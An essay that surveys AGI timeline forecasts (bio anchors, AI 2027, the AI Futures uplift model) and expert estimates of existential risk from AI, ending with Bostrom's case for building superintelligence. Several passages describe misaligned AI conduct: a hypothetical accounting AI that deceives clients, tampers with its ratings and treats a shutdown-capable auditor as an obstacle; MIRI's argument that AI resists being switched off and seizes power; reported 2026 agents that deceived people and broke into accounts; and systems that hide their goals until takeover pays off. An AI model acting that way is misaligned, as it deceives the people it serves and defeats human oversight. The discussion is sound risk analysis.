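- Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The successful prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which most of the tournament's forecasters had thought very unlikely. The claims in the ledger were chosen because they were the most attention-grabbing, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

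Todd, by contrast, thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18. Both assessments can be correct, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a failure in the ledger but is a fairly small error compared with LEAP's on FrontierMath. Todd also estimates that recent progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios.

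Murphy and colleagues report that company leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If someone predicted in 2025 that AGI was three years away, and it took one to three times as long, as Todd's rule suggests, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2034. That is more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's even-odds date. But Todd's rule comes from predictions about the next few months, many of them about products that companies were already building. Simon was also an expert talking about his own field, and his error shows how badly such a rule can fail when nobody yet knows how to build what is being predicted.

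## Models that calculate an arrival date

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. They estimate what building it would take, measure how quickly developers are approaching that level, and work out when they would reach it. Unlike a survey, a model lets anyone change an input and see how far the date moves, though the most important inputs are often guesses.

### Biological anchors

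In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential early model. It forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much.

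The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra compared AI training with the computation behind the brain. She used six comparisons, or anchors, because nobody knows which is right.

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The work one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
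| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience is needed to tell whether a change has improved a system. A system learning to predict the next word gets this feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might not get it for years. Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

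She then assumed that training methods would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. These assumptions produced an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She gave 2050 as her median.

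### How one input moved the date by 14 years

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains why 2050 now looks too late. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's projected growth rates with the actual ones. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Developers also lengthened their training runs, which she had not allowed for.

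Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations. In a simplified calculation, the medium-horizon anchor requires about 300 billion times as many. "Effective computation" is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it.

| Growth rates | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to grow 300-billion-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5-fold | 29 | 2049 |
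| Cotra's, with efficiency corrected | 5.6-fold | 15 | 2035 |
| All corrected | 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |

This leaves out Cotra's spending cap and the burst of growth she expected before 2025, but the first date is still close to her median. The last date is close to 2030, which Crox got when he put the corrected rates into a later model by Tom Davidson.

Cotra's efficiency figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for general intelligence because she thought researchers would improve more quickly on a narrow, well-defined task. Later research suggested the opposite, because the easy gains on an old task soon run out while much remains to be improved at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other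 main one. She also wrote in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

Sarma and colleagues note that efficiency gains may matter more than growth in hardware. These gains are also hard to forecast, especially when companies keep their best methods secret.

### Whether the anchors meant anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the start that nobody can derive a good estimate from something they don't understand. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) builds on this objection, arguing that averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the right thing, but not when they have no connection to the answer. Most of the computation behind the evolution anchor took place in nematode worms, so it is of little use in working out how to build a thinking machine.

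Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This supports the estimate more than it supports the method. It is more reassuring that the choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, and growth would cover that difference in 33 years at Cotra's rates but in 13 at the corrected ones.

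*Contra Alexander's half-defence* also argues that reasoning models broke the pattern Cotra relied on. Each new GPT model had used about 100 times as much training computation as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from thinking for longer before answering. A commenter defending Cotra points out that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training computation for long.

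Sarma and colleagues describe several successors to Cotra's model. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Barnett and Besiroglu's *The Direct Approach* (2023) uses no biological comparisons, and GATE (Erdil and colleagues, 2025) connects AI forecasts to a model of the economy. Sarma and colleagues value such models for making their assumptions explicit, but found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model.

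### *AI 2027* and the curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story with forecasts attached. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen were the main authors, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the year in the title was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team began writing in 2024, rather than a result of the attached model. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was later, but the team still thought 2027 was among the most likely years, and moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The team produced the timeline forecast late in the project, mostly to explain their reasoning.

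That forecast estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated time horizons, the lengths of the tasks AI can complete. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. In some simulations later doublings also took 4.5 months, and in others each took 10% less time than the one before.

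In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, found a serious problem with the accelerating version. If each doubling takes 10% less time, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total stays below 45 months for any n, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach that horizon from two starting points, excluding any speed-up from AI doing research.

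| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the accelerating curve, starting with AI that is 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by about eight months. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the 10%. That figure was initially neither justified in detail nor treated as uncertain, though Lifland later added uncertainty about it.

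One reason to expect some acceleration is that a machine that could finish any project a person can would have no finite horizon, so the curve would eventually have to turn upward. But that doesn't show when or how sharply it would turn. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit with past data. That may answer some of titotal's complaints, but not this one, because a forecast should depend on how capable AI is today.

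FutureSearch, which co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, according to a post that Longterm Wiki copied.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It has three milestones:

- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
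- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Clerk, the imaginary system that does desk work at the 95th percentile, meets LEAP's definition of AGI but does not reach the second milestone.

The model first estimates how much effective computation an automated coder requires, then simulates how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The AI Futures Project's August version estimates this requirement in three ways. Time horizons are the easiest to measure, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Revenue is also easy to observe, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points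 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is roughly a year's progress, though the project expects this growth to slow.

They give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. It is harder to measure than the others, but they find it easier to say what level of uplift would correspond to an automated coder.

### Working through the uplift model

The simplest version has three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and D the doubling time, the wait is

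D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The other rows of the table give the results for different inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Target | Months to wait | Automated coder arrives |
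|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | February 2030 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 20 | 66 | February 2032 |

Reducing today's benefit from 100% to 20% delays arrival by only a year, because at this pace a little over two doublings make up the difference. The doubling time matters more, since doubling it doubles the wait. Every row gives a date before 2040. To predict a date in the 2040s, a forecaster has to expect the exponential trend to slow or stop, not just dispute the starting point.

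### What the uplift figures rest on

The starting figure of 2 is a compromise between conflicting estimates. METR's second trial of developers implies an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, of which coding is only a part.

The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. In one Anthropic survey, 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025. Seven months later, a survey about a newer model gave a geometric mean of 4. Uplift minus one had risen from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. The authors lengthen this to 3.5 months because the newer model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it to five months, partly because two colleagues he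 respects feel that progress is slower. But the surveys used different kinds of average, and the first covered only heavy users, so they are a poor basis for a growth rate.

The paper accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown. This holds if staff exaggerate the benefit (uplift minus one) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their speed by a constant factor. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. If staff in the two surveys overestimated by the same factor, the true uplifts would be about 0.8 and 2.7. The first is below 1, so the formula would give no doubling time.

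Better measurements are hard to get. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much they get done. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, write that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which research ideas to pursue. They want companies to record how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than staff.

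A reader of the August update questioned the link between uplift and firing programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of coding instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. Engineers are then 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's target, but a company that fired them would never finish anything. The full model's assumption that AI will eventually learn the remaining tasks may well be correct, but it can't be inferred from a trend in uplift.

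All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results before choosing but concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased", and Lifland had seen the simple uplift results before he chose his uplift inputs for the full model.

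### Dates that move in both directions

When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's estimate of December 2028. By December 2025, his median for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. In April 2026 they moved these to mid-2030 and mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August forecasts were slightly earlier still.

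The April change came partly from new data, since METR had revised its measurements and new models had kept up the faster trend. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that alone would move the date about six months earlier.

Judgement also explains much of the two-year gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland. In an earlier post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest cause, apart from their choices of inputs, was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents would lead.

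In August 2026 the authors also judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario puts an automated coder at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the coder would arrive after 28 months, in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

The story predicted that Chinese models would trail American ones by six months, close to the seven months its authors now estimate. It was wrong that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The grade is a reasonable check on the early part of the story, but most of that part describes fairly steady progress. The explosive part, in which AI takes over the research, has not yet been tested.

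### Why the dates are so much earlier than the panels'

LEAP's experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s, and the AI Impacts survey gives 2047 as the date for machines that can do every task. The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder around 2028 to 2030, nearly two decades before the survey's date and nearly three before LEAP's. Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, since a machine could replace programmers without being able to do a lawyer's or a manager's job. But the project expects top-expert-dominating AI, a stricter standard than LEAP's, to follow within years, because automated coders would speed up the research that makes AI better at everything else.

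This step has the least evidence behind it. The August version made it slower by adding the time it takes to train a new model with each improvement, which the earlier version had left out by mistake. Brendan Halstead, the third author, worries that there may be other bottlenecks like this, so he sets a minimum of six months for the step in a quarter of his simulations. But the model could also be too slow, because it leaves out the help AI might give in designing and making chips.

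The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Panelists and survey respondents were not told to assume this. Under this assumption, Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, after lowering the model's 70% to allow for its flaws. If there were a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would cut his 60% to 10%, his overall estimate would be about 43%. The assumption matters, but it can't explain gaps of two or three decades.

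The modellers and the panelists probably differ most in how much they trust recent trends. The modellers assume exponential growth will continue and later accelerate, whereas most panelists seem to expect obstacles that nobody has identified yet. On short-term questions about coding and mathematics, the modellers have been more accurate, as LEAP's forecasts of time horizons show. Even so, Lifland suspected that his 2025 model had left something out, so he chose a later date than it gave, and he now thinks he was right to do so.

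With Kokotajlo's numbers, the uplift model predicts that by August 2027 engineers at the leading companies will be about six times as fast with AI as without it. If careful experiments then find that they are only two or three times as fast, his doubling time is too short, and an automated coder by mid-2028 will look unlikely.

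## How likely experts think an existential catastrophe is

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad range from under 0.5% to more than 90%. The estimates differ partly because people answered questions about different events, but much of the difference comes from disagreement about one argument.

### From superintelligence to catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its bluntest title in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shorter statement that they wrote with four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. In outline, the argument runs:

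1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. AI that can complete long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently, because such projects require it.
3. More resources and control help with almost any goal, and being switched off hinders it.
4. Current training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore try to take control from people, and would succeed.

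Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates step 1 with a program designed to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, not make it start playing to win. But this shows only that a system can become more intelligent without its goals changing. In practice, more intelligent systems might still tend to have certain goals, so a lot depends on which goals training gives them.

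Developers might train a far more capable successor to Clerk, the imaginary system that does desk work, to run an accounting firm by rewarding it whenever clients rate its work highly. The developers want good accounts, but the system could learn to pursue high ratings instead. While it is weak, producing good accounts may be the best way to get high ratings. A more powerful system might get higher ratings by deceiving clients or taking over the computer that stores the ratings. An auditor who could switch it off would then be an obstacle, even though nobody had given it an instinct for survival.

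Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings, has a similar worry about real systems. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard the method as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for scoring well, whether or not it helps anyone.

MIRI supports step 4 with an analogy to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up pursuing rough substitutes, such as sweet food, which stopped working well once factories could produce unlimited sweets. The analogy is weakened by the fact that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at, whereas language models learn from human writing, which is full of concepts like honesty and harm. Training may therefore have something much closer to the intended goal to build on. Training could still fail,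 but the analogy to evolution is a poor basis for near-certainty that it will.

MIRI also stresses that developers cannot read a neural network's goals from its inner workings. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, object that this opacity does not prove the network has an autonomous strategy. They are right, but opacity makes it easier for developers to miss a bad goal if there is one.

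MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. MIRI doubts that developers could learn from failures with a superintelligence, as engineers ordinarily do, because they might get only one try. A system with no chance of taking over might behave well whatever its goals were, so tests at that stage could not show what it would do once it had the chance.

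Christiano's estimates are lower but still alarming. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people might well die, but that even a takeover without deaths would end human self-determination.

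A week later, Paul Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of a takeover within the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. He has in mind AI systems that can plan, model how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Clerk wouldn't qualify, because it performs only at the 95th percentile.

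| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
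| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Views on whether AGI is realistic affect the feasibility estimate in the top row. Someone convinced by Landgrebe and Smith that machines can never match human intelligence might put feasibility near zero, which would bring the risk near zero too. Setting feasibility to 100% raises the risk only to about 8% (5.1% divided by 0.65), because Carlsmith already put feasibility at 65%. The current forecasts of LEAP's experts imply a similar chance of AGI by 2065, about 60%, though LEAP defines AGI differently.

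In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He must have become more worried about at least one later step, because even certainty about feasibility would have raised the estimate only to 8%.

Raising the probabilities of the later steps could increase the result much more. If feasibility is certain and the three middle probabilities rise from 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60%, the risk is 22%. The six probabilities would have to average more than 98% for the risk to reach 90%, the figure MIRI gives for a world without a strong policy response.

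The last premise is a value judgement, because a person might expect the machines that replaced humanity to create a good future. Carlsmith allows for this possibility but gives it little weight. He accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, provided that people choose it and AI does not force it on them. Lowering the last premise to 50% would reduce his overall estimate to 2.7%.

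Christiano's figures imply more pessimism about the later steps than Carlsmith's did in 2021. Without a slowdown, Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a takeover risk significantly above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must put the chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover within that year above 30%. The probabilities Carlsmith gave his last four premises multiply to about 10%, even though he allowed until 2070. But the systems Carlsmith considered only need to beat people at certain powerful tasks, so they would probably be less dangerous than a superintelligence.

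### What the surveys and panels asked

Larger groups of experts have mostly given lower estimates, though not for the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of both the AI Impacts survey and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. LEAP's figures come from Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

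| Source | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, assuming HLMI exists | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Depends on version | 5% or 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
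| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |

People often quote the AI Impacts survey as showing that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The range comes from four questions. The 38% is for "extremely bad" outcomes once machines can do every task (HLMI). The other three questions were about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and each went to a different random group:

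- 47% gave at least a 10% chance that AI advances would cause it.
- 51% did so when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause.
- 41% did so when the question covered only the next 100 years.

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance, but naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine. These answers are too rough for a difference of a few percentage points to mean much.

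In the same survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers also rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median researcher considered only one of these, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not. This suggests that many researchers doubted step 3 of MIRI's argument, or doubted that it would apply to real systems by 2043.

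An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The event in LEAP's question, the loss of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, might do neither. It would mean over 800 million deaths, which would be worse than any war in history, but most people might survive and could eventually rebuild. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a much larger share of its population. LEAP's question also leaves out a takeover in which nobody dies, which could be existential if it were permanent. The same experts' estimate of existential risk could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

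LEAP's results show how much the danger depends on AGI. In the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert attributes about 30% of all the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI. In the rapid scenario, where AI at least matches the best humans, that share is about two-thirds. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gives only a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, while Christiano gives about a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a single year. A takeover need not kill anyone, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

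### Why four months of argument did not settle it

The tournament's organisers wanted participants to learn from each other. According to an analysis by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters went through four stages of discussion over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Even so, the AI experts' final median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

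Different views about whether AGI will arrive explain little of this gap. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 87%, though only five of those experts answered. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its AGI estimate gives a risk of about 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.4% for experts if AGI arrives, still nearly a sevenfold difference.

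Superforecasters saw only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while experts of all kinds put it at 19%. Most superforecasters expected AGI but doubted that it would transform the economy, and people with that view are unlikely to think that AI will wipe out humanity.

Nothing that happened during those four months could show which group was right, and no forecaster could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Superforecasters could suspect that the experts studied these dangers because they already feared them. Experts could answer that superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next few years. One team disagreed about timing because, by its own account, some members extrapolated from the latest models and others from 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI.

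Both groups underestimated how fast AI would advance, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is some reason to prefer the experts' view of future progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether very capable AI would be deadly.

### No base rate

Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened. Superintelligence has no obvious precedent, so their estimates depend largely on which comparison they choose. People have feared many new technologies, and none has ended humanity, which suggests a tiny risk. But humans now control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because they are more intelligent, which suggests the risk is large.

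Neither comparison is very good. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about a technology it has never had, and if humanity had died out, no one would be left to record it. Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but don't control the fate of mice, and people can shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans turned out.

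Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, go further and question the practice of calculating such risks at all. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many precise-looking probabilities for futures that nobody can verify. In their view, the numbers make these guesses look objective. They cite a paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, which by their account suggests that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the risk to about 0.05%, a more exact figure than any evidence could support.

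Carlsmith replies that words like "significant risk" are even less clear than rough numbers and make it harder to find out where people disagree. He describes his own estimates as unstable and asks readers to hold them "very lightly". He chose 2070 as his deadline partly so that many readers would live to see whether he was right. Refusing to estimate the risk also doesn't avoid taking a position on it, because a government acts on some view of the danger whether it allows superintelligence or forbids it. These are good reasons to use numbers, but they don't show that any particular estimate can be trusted.

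### Stacked assumptions

Bareis and colleagues also criticize the papers for building one assumption on another. Many treat AGI as inevitable, and almost none discuss the chips, money and politics it would depend on. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that treat AI progress as automatic. It applies less to Carlsmith, who gives separate probabilities for feasibility and incentives and discusses competition between developers at length. The factors these papers leave out can also raise the risk. A shortage of chips would slow AI down, but rivalry between governments might make them less careful.

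Splitting a claim into many uncertain steps usually produces a low probability, which can be too low. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, readers have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. If they are still picturing today's world, they will probably choose too low a number. In a discussion of his report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts this danger but points out that people who judge a claim as a whole may overlook how many things have to happen for it to come true.

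*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests asking what has to go right instead of what has to go wrong. Suppose survival requires researchers to find a method for aligning superintelligence, every developer to use that method, and the method to keep working as AI improves. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, all three happen 73% of the time. That leaves a 27% risk, about five times Carlsmith's original figure, from assumptions that sound fairly optimistic. The choice of which probabilities to multiply can therefore matter as much as the evidence, and a careful forecaster would try it both ways.

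### Correction along the way

People may also notice dangerous behaviour and fix it before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith thinks serious failures would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents greatly reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. His calculation already includes such corrections. He gives the fifth premise a 40% probability, which means he thought people would more likely than not keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage.

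LEAP's experts expect warnings too. Their median forecast is a 62% chance that, by 2050, an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They also see a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In 2026, AI agents deceived people and broke into accounts to complete tasks, which warned developers while the damage was still limited.

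Correction could fail even if people see the warnings. A safer system might cost more or work less well, so a cautious company could lose customers to a reckless one. Developers might fix the visible behaviour without changing the goal behind it. A system with long-term goals might then behave well for years, until seizing power became worth the risk. Christiano adds that if a company paused to make its AI safe, a rival that had stolen the model might carry on.

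Both the optimists and the pessimists on LEAP's panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Governments often take years to agree on and enforce new safety rules. If automated AI research sped up as quickly as Chan and colleagues calculate it might, the first serious warning could come only months before the arrival of a system that nobody could switch off.

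## The transhumanist case for building superintelligence

Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may still want to build it if the reward is large enough and life without it is bad enough. Transhumanists argue that both are true, because life beyond present human limits might be much better than any life people know, and ageing will kill most people now alive.

### What posthuman life might be worth

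In a 2008 essay, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom argues that people already value the capacities that posthumans would have more of, such as health, intellect and emotional depth. People try to avoid dementia, and they value being able to follow a proof or enjoy music. If losing such a capacity is bad, gaining more of it is probably good, unless humans already have the ideal amount. Bostrom and Toby Ord use the same idea in their "reversal test". Under this test, anyone who thinks it would be bad to make people either more or less intelligent should explain why the present level is best.

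People have built their families and careers around lives of about eighty years, so they might lose something if they lived for a thousand. Bostrom suggests that humans may be no more able to imagine posthuman life than chimpanzees are to imagine philosophy. That could explain why such a life sounds unappealing, but it is also a reason to doubt anyone who feels sure it would be good. The transhumanist case is more convincing for thirty extra healthy years than for a complete transformation.

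Drugs or genetic engineering might eventually provide some of these benefits without superintelligence. Enthusiasts want superintelligence largely because they expect its benefits to arrive within their lifetimes. Ray Kurzweil predicts that tiny devices will connect human brains to computers in the 2030s, and that by 2045 this merger will have made people about a million times more intelligent. In his view, machines would extend people instead of competing with them. But if the machine part of a mind were a million times as capable as the brain, the brain would probably contribute little.

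Company leaders make more modest promises. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggests that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, curing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan to about 150. OpenAI's Sam Altman expects intelligence and energy to become extremely abundant in the 2030s.

### Why a 97% risk could be worth taking

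Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, and the only alternative is never to launch it, launching raises life expectancy when

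(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the reward and on how people value it:

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% |
| 1,400 more years, with typical risk aversion | 93% |
| 1,400 more years, valuing each year 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| The same discounting, but life also becomes twice as good | 72% |
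| 115 more years, roughly what Amodei's 150-year lifespan would give a 35-year-old | 65% |
| 60 more years | 33% |

Bostrom gives the first and last figures, and the others follow from his formulas. Discounting makes a big difference because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 are worth 18.

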